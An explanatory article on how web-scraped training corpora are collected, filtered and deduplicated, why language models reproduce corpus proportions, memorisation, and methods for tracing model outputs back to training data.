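# How noise and skew in web-scraped training text shape what language models reproduce

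## What is in a web-scraped training corpus?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a corpus, the body of text its developers train it on, and most of that text usually comes from the web. People didn't write the web to train models, and it contains a lot of spam, menus, error messages and duplicated text. Some sites, languages and years also make up far more of it than others. All of this goes into training unless someone removes it, which can have other effects on the corpus.

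Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not behave like an assistant. Later stages, together called post-training, use example dialogues and feedback to turn the base model into an assistant.

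Pretraining is a much larger phase than post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI published everything, including the training text. For the larger model, pretraining and two short follow-up stages took about 47 days, most of that time on 5.5 trillion tokens, while post-training took about nine days.

### From web page to training text

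Before a model can learn from a bread recipe on a small cooking blog, a crawler (a program that visits web pages and saves copies) must fetch the page. A few large companies run their own crawlers. Most other developers who disclose their sources start with data from Common Crawl, a small Californian non-profit that has crawled the web since 2008 and shares the results for free. Baack (2024) reports in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* that more than 80% of the tokens for GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT, came from Common Crawl.

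Common Crawl cannot fetch everything, and since 2017 it has chosen almost entirely by links. It gives each domain (wikipedia.org, say) a score called harmonic centrality:

H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

The sum runs over all other domains y, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. A domain that links directly to the blog adds 1 to the blog's score, a domain two links away adds 1/2, and a domain three links away adds 1/3. All linking domains count equally at a given distance, whereas Google's PageRank gives more weight to links from important pages. The crawler is more likely to visit a domain with a higher score, and it fetches more of that domain's pages. New pages and pages the crawler has not fetched for a while get a bonus, and a monthly quota sets the cut-off. The recipe's chance of being collected therefore depends mostly on the links that lead to the blog and hardly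 at all on the recipe's quality.

If the crawler never fetches a page, no later filter can recover it, as Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, all of the Common Crawl Foundation, point out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026). When it does fetch a page, the archive stores the HTML, and an extraction program has to separate the main text, such as a recipe, from the menus and cookie notices around it. Often there is little to extract. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) starts from 194.9 billion Common Crawl captures, of which only 58% were successful fetches with at least 500 characters of cleaned text.

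Ettinger and colleagues then filtered 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls, the last in December 2024. Their first rules removed addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, texts that were too short or too long, and pages with too many symbols, too much internal repetition or stock spam phrases. A small language-identification program then kept only documents with English text, so even good pages in other languages were removed. These steps left 38.8 billion documents.

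The team then removed duplicates, starting with exact copies, which cut the pool by two thirds, to 12.8 billion documents. Removing near-copies, such as the same article on several sites under different headers, reduced it to 9.8 billion. From each group of near-copies, the team kept the one with the latest crawl date. It then removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more from within the documents, which took out 14% of the remaining text and left 9.7 billion documents.

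The team then used trained classifiers to sort these documents by topic and quality score. It chose its own mix for the final corpus, with several copies of the best-scoring pages and none of the worst. About 3.15 billion web documents contributed at least one token to the training run. That is roughly one in eighty of the documents it started with, although many of the rest were duplicates or in other languages.

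### Noise, skew and bias

People use "bias" for nearly any flaw in a corpus or a model, which makes it hard to tell what caused what. It helps to separate flaws in the training text from flaws in the model's output.

Noise is text that is corrupted, repeated or nearly empty of information. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues examined ten large corpora in *What's In My Big Data?* (2023). The most frequent duplicate in one of them, OSCAR, was a request that visitors register before logging in, which appeared 1.8 million times.

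Skew is a difference between the proportions in a corpus and those in a stated reference. English usually makes up nearly half of a monthly crawl, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). That is too much relative to the world's population, roughly a fifth of whom speak English. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that 50.5% of pages on the million most visited websites were mainly in English, and against that reference there is almost no skew. A claim that a corpus is skewed towards English therefore needs to name its reference. The right reference depends on what the model is for, which can't be determined by counting web pages.

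Bias is a systematic deviation of a model's output from a stated standard. For example, if a model answers 911 nine times in ten when users ask for the emergency number without naming a country, but only a third of those users live where 911 works, its output is biased relative to where its users live. Skew in the corpus may well be the cause, but post-training can also add or remove bias, so attributing the bias to the corpus requires evidence.

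Duplicates are both noise and a source of skew. A text copied across a thousand sites counts a thousand times as much as one that appears only once. Ettinger and colleagues note that heavily duplicated documents tend to be somewhat better than others, so removing the extra copies also removed a weak sign of quality from their corpus.

### Why Common Crawl is not a representative sample

Common Crawl's crawl engineer told Baack that the archive is very small compared with the number of web addresses known to exist, and its staff reject the idea that it is a copy of the web. Even Wikipedia is only partly included. The archive's small size is partly deliberate, because the director thought a crawl ten times as large would reach lower-ranked pages and bring in more junk.

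How a crawl selects pages matters more than its size. Around half of the addresses in a monthly crawl have appeared in an earlier one, because domains with many links score high every time. Paris and colleagues modelled the crawls of 2020 to 2025 as repeated draws from a pool of domains, some of which are replaced between draws. A single rate of turnover for the whole pool did not fit the data. A model with a permanent core, which the crawler reaches every time, and a changing remainder fitted much better, and the core made up about 40% of the domains. The core's share of any one crawl is higher still, because the crawler reaches only part of the remainder. A core that never changes is an idealisation, and the model still did not fully fit the remainder, but it does estimate how much the same well-connected domains recur. Baack observes that this recurrence disadvantages communities that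 already have little presence online.

Common Crawl's machines are in the United States, so sites with several language versions tend to serve them the English one. The crawl also lacks pages behind a login, which include much of social media.

However, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared a billion tokens from a 2025 crawl by Common Crawl with the million most visited sites, and found a similar broad mix of languages and topics, though the crawl had less adult material and more German. This similarity doesn't establish that the crawl has a representative selection of sites within each topic or of pages within each site.

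### Which sites have withdrawn

Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Compliance is voluntary, but the main AI companies' crawlers and Common Crawl's have respected these files in the tests that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite. In September 2025, the pair collected the files of the top million sites. Of these sites, 9.5% listed Common Crawl's crawler as unwanted and 10.6% listed OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot.

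Those averages conceal most of what is interesting. A quarter of the thousand most visited sites blocked GPTBot, against 4% of shopping sites. Among 3,668 news outlets the figure was 34.2%, and it varied enormously with the kind of outlet, as rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check:

| News outlets | Share blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
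| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

One website's ratings are weak evidence for this, but a measure that does not depend on them gives a similar result for politics. The researchers sorted about 15,000 domains by the party registration of the Twitter users who shared them. Of the domains with a balanced audience, 18.5% blocked GPTBot, compared with about 7% of the strongly partisan domains on either side. In September 2022, before blocking increased sharply, balanced and partisan domains blocked Common Crawl at similar rates (2.6% and 3.0%).

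It is less clear how much blocking has changed the corpora. In FineWeb, a cleaned English version of Common Crawl, sources with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% of tokens in the 2020 release to 0.26% in the 2025 release. The paper's figures for partisan sites are hard to reconcile. Their share rises by 12% between 2020 and 2025 in one passage, and by roughly half from before 2023 to after it in another. The share probably did rise, but by an uncertain amount, and the paper does not attribute the change to blocking. FineWeb also improved in one respect, as the portion that passes a test of educational quality rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

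A robots.txt file also affects only future crawls. More than 20% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset, took from crawls before 2024 come from domains that now bar Common Crawl from those same pages. A corpus is therefore likely to contain a newspaper's older articles but lack its recent ones. Companies that pay for access may not have this gap, since the *Wall Street Journal* and *Le Monde*, for instance, allow OpenAI's crawlers under licence but block others.

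### What the audits found

Elazar and colleagues counted where the documents in several corpora came from. No single domain dominates C4, an early cleaned version of Common Crawl. Even its largest domain by tokens, patents.google.com, supplies well under 1%. Other corpora are more concentrated. Google.com accounts for over 5% of the documents in the English part of mC4, C4's multilingual successor, and arxiv.org, a repository of scientific papers, accounts for more than 12% of RedPajama, an open imitation of the corpus for Meta's first Llama model. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cite earlier audits showing that C4 is heavily weighted towards Wikipedia, patents and American news, and that most of its documents appeared after 2011.

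In the 2023 audit, about half of RedPajama's documents were duplicates, as were over 60% of those in The Pile, another open corpus, whose makers had repeated some sources on purpose. These percentages include every document with at least one identical copy, counting the original. The Pile had 139 million such documents in 64.6 million groups, so keeping one from each group would remove about 74 million, or 35% of the corpus. In contrast, the two thirds for Olmo 3 is the share that was removed, which suggests how repetitive a collection of raw crawls is.

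C4 had no exact duplicates left, but it still contained large numbers of pages built from a single template, such as a telephone directory with one page per number, and documents that shuffle the same keywords to attract search engines. A string of ten question marks appears in it 9 million times.

The Olmo 3 corpus is more recent and much more heavily processed. Ettinger and colleagues report both the pool of cleaned text and what they drew from it for pretraining:

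| Source | Tokens in pool | Tokens in final mix | Share of mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Program code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% |
| Scientific papers with LaTeX | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

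The mix contains three times as much code as the pool and over four times as much mathematics, because the team repeated those sources. It contains only about half as much ordinary web text as the pool. The general web pages run to December 2024, while the Wikipedia text stops at March 2023.

The leading companies publish nothing comparable. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 releases against a fixed list of criteria. For 27 of them, the developers had released the finished model but little of what went into it. None of those 27 met the criterion for a breakdown of the corpus by domain, and two met the criterion for languages. Meta's report on the first Llama listed the model's data sources and their proportions, but the company's later reports have no equivalent list.

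European Union law now requires model providers to publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must name the crawlers, the collection period and the top 10% of scraped domains. As of August 2026, the research group AIAL had assessed 39 of these summaries and counted 20 as still missing, according to its *Enforcement day is here!* AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists models without a summary, including some from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Maynard compared the available summaries in *eu ai act training transparency* and found that they give the amounts of data only in coarse size bands. Domain lists and size bands do not show proportions, so outsiders still cannot determine the skew in these corpora.

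## Why does a model reproduce the proportions of its training text?

The make-up of a corpus matters because pretraining pushes a model to match it. Nobody has to program this in. It follows from the quantity that the training software minimises, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average over the whole corpus is the cross-entropy loss:

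L = −(1/N) Σ log q(yᵢ | xᵢ)

N is the number of tokens, yᵢ is the i-th token, xᵢ is the text before it, and q is the model's probability. The right token adds almost nothing to the loss when the model gives it a probability near 1, but adds a lot as that probability approaches 0.

A phrase might occur ten times in a corpus, seven times before "tea" and three times before "coffee". If the model gives "tea" the probability q and "coffee" the rest, its average loss over the ten cases is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). This loss is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.61 with natural logarithms, compared with 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.76 at q = 0.9. If the model gave "tea" a probability of 1, the loss would be infinite because "coffee" also occurs.

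The same holds for any number of continuations. Write p(y|x) for the share of the occurrences of x in the corpus that y follows. The average loss after x then splits into two parts:

−Σ p(y|x) log q(y|x) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The entropy H(p) depends only on the corpus, so no model can reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q) is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives every continuation the same share as the corpus does.

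The training loss does not depend on whether the text is true. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions followed a consistent false rule, the models gave the correct one 44% to 49% of the pair's total probability, close to its 50% share of the corpus. When the errors were random, the largest model (86 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts) gave the correct solution 59%, while smaller ones showed no such preference. Another consistent rule, which corrupted only one step of the working, also got slightly less probability than the correct solution. Frequency in the training text is therefore a good first approximation of what a model reproduces, with some advantage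 for correct solutions when errors have no pattern. That advantage may be specific to subjects like mathematics, where a model can learn a rule that gives the right answer, which it cannot do for facts such as a person's date of birth.

In general English corpora, 83% of uses of "may" express possibility rather than permission, and 84% of uses of "must" express something like obligation rather than a conclusion, as in "you must be tired". *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models trained on general text leaned towards these more common senses, although several small models showed no clear tendency either way for "must".

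This applies most directly to base models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives a related property, calibration, from the cross-entropy objective. When a calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining. Post-training can use other objectives and may move a model away from both calibration and the proportions of the corpus.

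### How a prompt selects among sources

A corpus combines many sources, and they often disagree. The corpus's conditional distribution is then a weighted average over the sources s:

p(y|x) = Σ p(s|x) p(y|s)

Here p(s|x) is the probability that a text beginning with x comes from source s, and p(y|s) is the probability of the answer y in that source. (Strictly it should be p(y|x, s), since the prompt still matters within a source.)

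Suppose a corpus is 70% forum posts and 30% reference works. Suppose also that the answer to "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" is "no" with probability 0.2 in forum posts and 0.9 in reference works. If the wording of the question is equally likely in both, the model's probability for "no" is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41.

The wording of a question can change the probability of "no" even when the corpus stays the same. If the question is in formal language that is nine times as likely in a reference work as in a forum post, the weight of the reference works becomes 0.3 × 9 = 2.7, against 0.7 for the forum. The reference works' share rises from 30% to 2.7/3.4, or about 79%, and the probability of "no" rises to about 0.76. If the question is instead in forum slang that is nine times as likely in a forum post as in a reference work, the probability falls to about 0.23.

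So a minority source can dominate the output when the prompt looks like that source. This is one reason a model's answers are hard to predict from the overall composition of its corpus, even with the full list of domains.

The formula describes what a good predictor's output has to look like, whatever goes on inside the model. A model doesn't contain a list of sources with weights attached. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) worked out a version of this idea for training text that comes from a mixture of simple statistical processes. To continue such a text, a model has to infer which hidden process generated the document so far, and they proved that the same inference lets it pick up a task from examples in a prompt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025)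 uses the same form, with latent "concepts" in place of sources.

Counting the answers a model gives without a cue can badly underestimate what it is able to produce. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) tested models on puzzles with several valid solutions. In one symbolic task, some solutions appeared in only 4% to 10% of uncued attempts, but when cued towards a particular solution, the models produced it 95% to 100% of the time on average. On logic puzzles the cued rate was lower, at 77% to 100%, but about the same for rare solutions as for the default one. The defaults in these tests depend on the order in which a model searches for solutions, so the results don't directly test the effect of corpus frequency.

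Users' prompts also favour some parts of the corpus over others. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, compared the output of 13 models with samples of human-written training text. On average, bullet points were about 30 times as frequent in the output, and semicolons were 3% as frequent. Mahapatra attributes this to users mostly asking for explanations, which draw on the formal, expository part of the corpus. The counts fit that account but don't test it, and for most of the models the comparison text was a stand-in for a corpus that nobody outside the company has seen.

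### How decoding exaggerates a majority

A model outputs probabilities, and a separate step called decoding turns them into text. The program can draw each token at random according to its probability, which preserves the proportions. Usually there is also a temperature setting T, which changes the probabilities before the draw:

q_T(y) = q(y)^(1/T) / Σ q(z)^(1/T)

The sum runs over all candidates z. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. In the limit at T = 0, this becomes greedy decoding, where the program always picks the most probable token. The table shows the effect on an answer with only one alternative, first for a 60/40 split and then for the knuckle question in its neutral and formal wordings.

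| Decoding | 60/40 split | "No", neutral wording | "No", formal wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 41% | 76% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 69% | 33% | 91% |
| Temperature 0.2 | 88% | 14% | over 99% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Under greedy decoding, an answer with a modest majority in the corpus becomes the only answer the model gives. A change in wording that raises an answer's probability from 0.41 to 0.76 therefore switches the model from never giving that answer to always giving it. Real answers involve a separate choice at each of many tokens, so the effect is rarely this exact, but greedy decoding still exaggerates the majority.

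Greedy decoding favours the most common single answer, even if that answer appears in less than half of the documents. If 40% of documents give the right answer and the other 60% are spread evenly over ten different mistakes, each mistake has only 6%, so greedy decoding picks the right answer every time. Scattered errors are therefore much less harmful than one popular misconception. Krestnikov points out that this also undermines a common test of whether models prefer the truth. The test compares the right answer with just one of the wrong ones, so a model that merely copies frequencies will pass it.

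### Rare facts

The explanation so far assumes a model that has reached the minimum of its loss. Real models don't reach it, and they are furthest from it where the relevant text is scarce.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of relevant training documents. For a question about which city the poet Dante was born in, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

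Questions about obscure things don't seem to be inherently harder, since human raters who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4 and another on C4 without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model was substantially less accurate on the questions that had many relevant documents before the removal. It also had 30% less text and 30% fewer training steps, which could explain some of the drop, and the counting method was crude (only a third of the documents they checked by hand contained enough to answer the question). Still, this experiment is much better evidence of cause and effect than the correlation alone.

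Training on a different corpus might not help much either. Across five corpora, including C4, The Pile and Wikipedia, the rank correlations between the document counts for the trivia questions ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, so facts that are rare in one corpus are mostly rare in the others.

Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a model would need something like a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. That estimate now looks too pessimistic, although the newer tests use different questions. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can recall the fact when asked, which an ordinary quiz doesn't distinguish. To test storage, they gave the model a Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact appears and checked whether it could supply the fact. To test recall, they asked about the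 fact without the passage, in two phrasings and in both directions (where did Oasis play their first gig, and who played their first gig at the Boardwalk?).

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the 2,150 facts. The results for Gemini 3 Pro show where popularity still matters:

| Gemini 3 Pro | Facts from least-viewed pages | Facts from most-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
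| Recalled without reasoning, if stored | 63.3% | 84.6% |

When the model could write out reasoning before it answered, recall of the rare facts rose by 20 points and recall of the popular ones by 11, so the gap shrank to 12.5 points. For the largest models, then, a shortage of text about a subject mainly makes stored facts harder to retrieve. But all of these facts come from Wikipedia, which developers probably include in their corpora. A fact that appears once on a small local website may well not be stored at all. Page views are also only a rough substitute for counts in the corpus.

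Frequency and model size can partly make up for each other. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked 8,913 of them against catalogues. They fitted the quality of the references with this formula:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, α, β and γ are fitted constants, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. In the middle of the curve, a tenfold larger literature added about 0.08 to the quality score, while a tenfold larger model in the Llama family added about 0.22. Model size and topic together explained 60% of the variation among the 16 models used for the main fit. S counts works in a catalogue rather than mentions in a corpus, and a big topic also has more famous papers to name, so the formula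 probably makes the role of training frequency seem better understood than it is.

### Familiar answers in the wrong place

Frequency in the training text can also cause errors on tasks where it should be irrelevant. In the mixture formula, the corpus sets the starting weights and the prompt provides evidence that shifts them. This suggests that the errors occur when the model can only partly work out what the prompt requires, so the starting weights still influence its answer.

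McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this on GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression*, using simple ciphers that shift every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding such a cipher is mechanical, so the likelihood of the hidden message shouldn't matter. GPT-4 got 51% right when the message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words. In one example, the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". It also gave 30 as the number of letters in a string of 29, and 30 is much more common than 29 in ordinary text.

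The frequency of the task also mattered. GPT-4 could multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it failed on an example with 7/5 and 31.

OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, reduced these effects but did not remove them. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that o1's accuracy on the ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. The gap between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared, but it returned when the tasks were made harder.

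Current models can do much harder things than decode these ciphers, so a test now needs a different task. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) altered 30 well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. A hundred human participants did the reverse, averaging 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered ones.

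The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and checked whether it could recite the rest. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to get that riddle right and the altered twin wrong. This ties the error to the particular text in the corpus, rather than to a general habit of giving clever answers to anything that looks like a riddle. None of the models used extended reasoning, which would probably reduce these mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a much smaller drop than the others.

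How often a training corpus mentions something is sometimes a useful clue to other facts about it. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the corpus of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the family described above. Larger countries tended to get more mentions (a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so picking the country mentioned more often is a workable way to guess which of two is larger. This method would wrongly pick France over Kazakhstan, which is more than four times as large.

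### Repeated passages and deduplication

When a long passage appears in the corpus in only one form, the corpus's conditional distribution gives the rest of the passage probability 1 after its opening. A model that fully minimized its training loss could therefore recite the whole corpus. Real models are usually far too small for that, so they rely on general patterns for most text and recite mainly what the corpus repeats.

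In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found a 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times in C4, a web-scraped dataset whose makers had already removed many duplicates. Lee and colleagues developed two ways to remove the remaining duplicates, and the Olmo 3 team's steps follow the same two ideas.

To find exact repeats, their software joins the whole corpus into one string and sorts every ending of that string alphabetically. For "banana", the sorted endings are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. Endings that start with the same text are next to each other, so a single pass down the list finds every repeated passage. The team removed repeats of 50 tokens or more.

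Near-copies, such as flight advertisements that differ only in the names of the cities, need another method. This method represents each document as the set of its five-token sequences and compares documents by their Jaccard index, the number of sequences they share divided by the number in either. Comparing every pair would take too long, so a technique called MinHash estimates the overlap from short signatures. The chance that it flags a pair with overlap s is 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰, which rises steeply from less than 2% at an overlap of 0.6 to more than 99% at 0.8. A slower comparison then checks the flagged pairs.

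Lee and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the original C4 corpus, on a version with near-copies removed, and on a version with exact repeats removed. They then had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one pass through the data, the model trained on the original C4 produced 1.9% of its tokens in passages of at least 50 tokens copied exactly from the corpus. This fell to 0.19% with near-copies removed and 0.14% with exact repeats removed. The models trained on the cleaned corpora predicted other text about as well or slightly better, even though those corpora were smaller.

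Repetition has a disproportionate effect partly because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole passage has a probability of about 0.5%. Raising each token's probability to 0.99 raises the passage's to about 61%, which makes exact reproduction over a hundred times more likely. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, cites work that found that memorisation rises more than proportionally with the number of copies, and that models memorise little of the text that the corpus rarely repeats.

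Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave models the openings of passages from their training text and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 50 tokens exactly. The success rate rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of times a passage was repeated in that text. It also rose with the length of the prompt and with model size, by 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. A 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the passages from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450. The sample deliberately contained a lot of repeated text, so these figures are not estimates of how much of a corpus a model memorises overall.

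The effect of repetition is hard to isolate in natural text because duplicated passages differ from other text in many ways besides their number. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by inserting chosen passages into a training corpus a random number of times, from 0 to 256. Models memorised the passages less when the same number of copies appeared in a corpus of 500 billion tokens rather than 100 billion, so memorisation depends on how frequent a passage is relative to the whole corpus. Larger models needed fewer copies to memorise a passage. When the passages appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them, but when they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorised more than if they had been spread throughout. Two corpora with identical proportions can therefore produce different models if the order of the text differs.

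Models do sometimes memorise whole books, but this is unusual. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most of the models had not memorised most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, however, had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter book and using decoding with no randomness, it could produce a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

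Deduplication reduces copying but doesn't end it. Lee and colleagues found that even models trained on deduplicated text copied more often when the prompt came from a passage that had duplicates in the original data, and Carlini and colleagues found some memorisation of text repeated only a few times. Deduplication can also do harm. Lee and colleagues warn that credits and attributions often recur across documents, so a filter may delete the author's name and leave the text.

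Deduplication also does not remove a claim that a thousand people have each put in their own words. In one experiment, Wei and colleagues inserted paraphrases of invented biographies into the training text instead of exact copies. The models could still supply the personal details. When the biographies were repeated many times and the prompt contained only a name, the larger model did better than one trained on exact copies.

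## How can a model's habit be traced to its training data?

When a model keeps using a phrase that is also common in its corpus, the corpus is the obvious explanation but not the only possible one. Researchers can search the corpus for the phrase, estimate how much individual documents affected the output, train a second model on different text, or remove the phrase and train again. Only retraining directly shows how the text affects the model, but it can take weeks, while a search takes seconds.

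### Searching the corpus

Reading trillions of tokens for every query would be far too slow. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using the kind of sorted list of endings that Lee and colleagues had used to find duplicates. To count a phrase, the software only has to find the first and last endings that start with it. Indexing RedPajama's 1.4 trillion tokens took about two days on one 128-core machine and used 10 terabytes of disk space. A count then takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, and anyone can run one on several open corpora through a public web page.

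*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds the longest stretches of a model's answer that occur word for word in its training text. The tool keeps the stretches with the rarest wording (23 for a 450-token answer), fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by the keywords they share with the conversation. For the largest OLMo 2 model, it searches all 4.6 trillion training tokens, including the post-training data, and takes about 4.5 seconds per answer.

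A match between a model's output and its training data shows that the wording was available to learn, but Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating it as a cause. Short matches are especially weak evidence. Liu, Min and colleagues examined human-written documents held out from The Pile. For the median token in these documents, the six tokens before it also occurred together somewhere in the rest of the corpus.

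Failing to find a match in the training corpus doesn't rule it out as the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did much worse than another method at finding the source of code snippets longer than 15 tokens once the variables had been renamed, because every new name breaks the match.

### Estimating the influence of a document

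The ideal test of a document would be to remove it, retrain the model and see what changes. Nobody can do this for billions of documents, so influence functions estimate the result from the finished model:

influence(z, a) = ∇L(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training document, a is the model's answer and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. If the gradients for z and a point in similar directions, a training step that makes the document more probable also makes the answer more probable. The Hessian, H, corrects for the curvature of the loss over the whole corpus. A large positive score means the answer would probably be less likely without the document.

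For a model with 8 billion parameters, H has 64 quintillion entries, so researchers use approximations. *TiKMiX* (2025) credits Anthropic researchers with applying one to a 50-billion-parameter model in 2023. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues scored all 365 million passages of C4 for an 8-billion-parameter model in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024). They compressed each passage's gradient to about 65,000 numbers, but the index still took 87 terabytes.

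Their results show that the passages that most influence a model's answer are not always the ones that state the fact. An ordinary keyword search found a passage stating the fact among its top ten results for 84.5% of the facts they tested, compared with 51.5% for the influence method. But when the team trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage, the influence method's passages raised the probability of the answer about 2.5 times as much as the keyword search's did. In one case, the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye had died in Addis Ababa, and the most influential passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed the city from the name, which a search for the fact would not reveal.

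Adding a step at the end of training differs from removing a passage from the start, but Chang and colleagues considered retraining impractical at this scale. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained small models on at most 5.6 billion tokens. They removed the sentences with a certain property, confirmed that the model lost the corresponding ability on some test items, and then checked whether the removed sentences had high influence scores for those items. For constructions like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-scoring sentences had the property. The figure was 30% for reflexives such as "himself" and at most 35% for facts. Many of the other top-scoring sentences were still relevant, in the way that "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

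Other checks are less encouraging. *STRIDE* (2026) compared influence estimates with results for 256 subsets of the pretraining data and found a correlation of only 0.09 to 0.15 for TracIn, an older method without the curvature correction.

The effect of removing many documents is also not the sum of their individual scores. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues ranked a small model's training documents by their influence on toxic output. Removing the top 10% reduced toxicity by 10% at most. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores mixed the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers instead suppressed the toxic stretches within documents,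 toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level.

### Training a matched twin

Researchers can test the effect of a whole corpus by training two models that differ only in their training text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, and a second model with the same design and training compute trained on FineWeb. Apart from chance variation between training runs, any difference between the two models comes from the text. This comparison supports a much firmer conclusion than a search or an influence score does, but it requires a second full training run and doesn't identify which property of the text is responsible.

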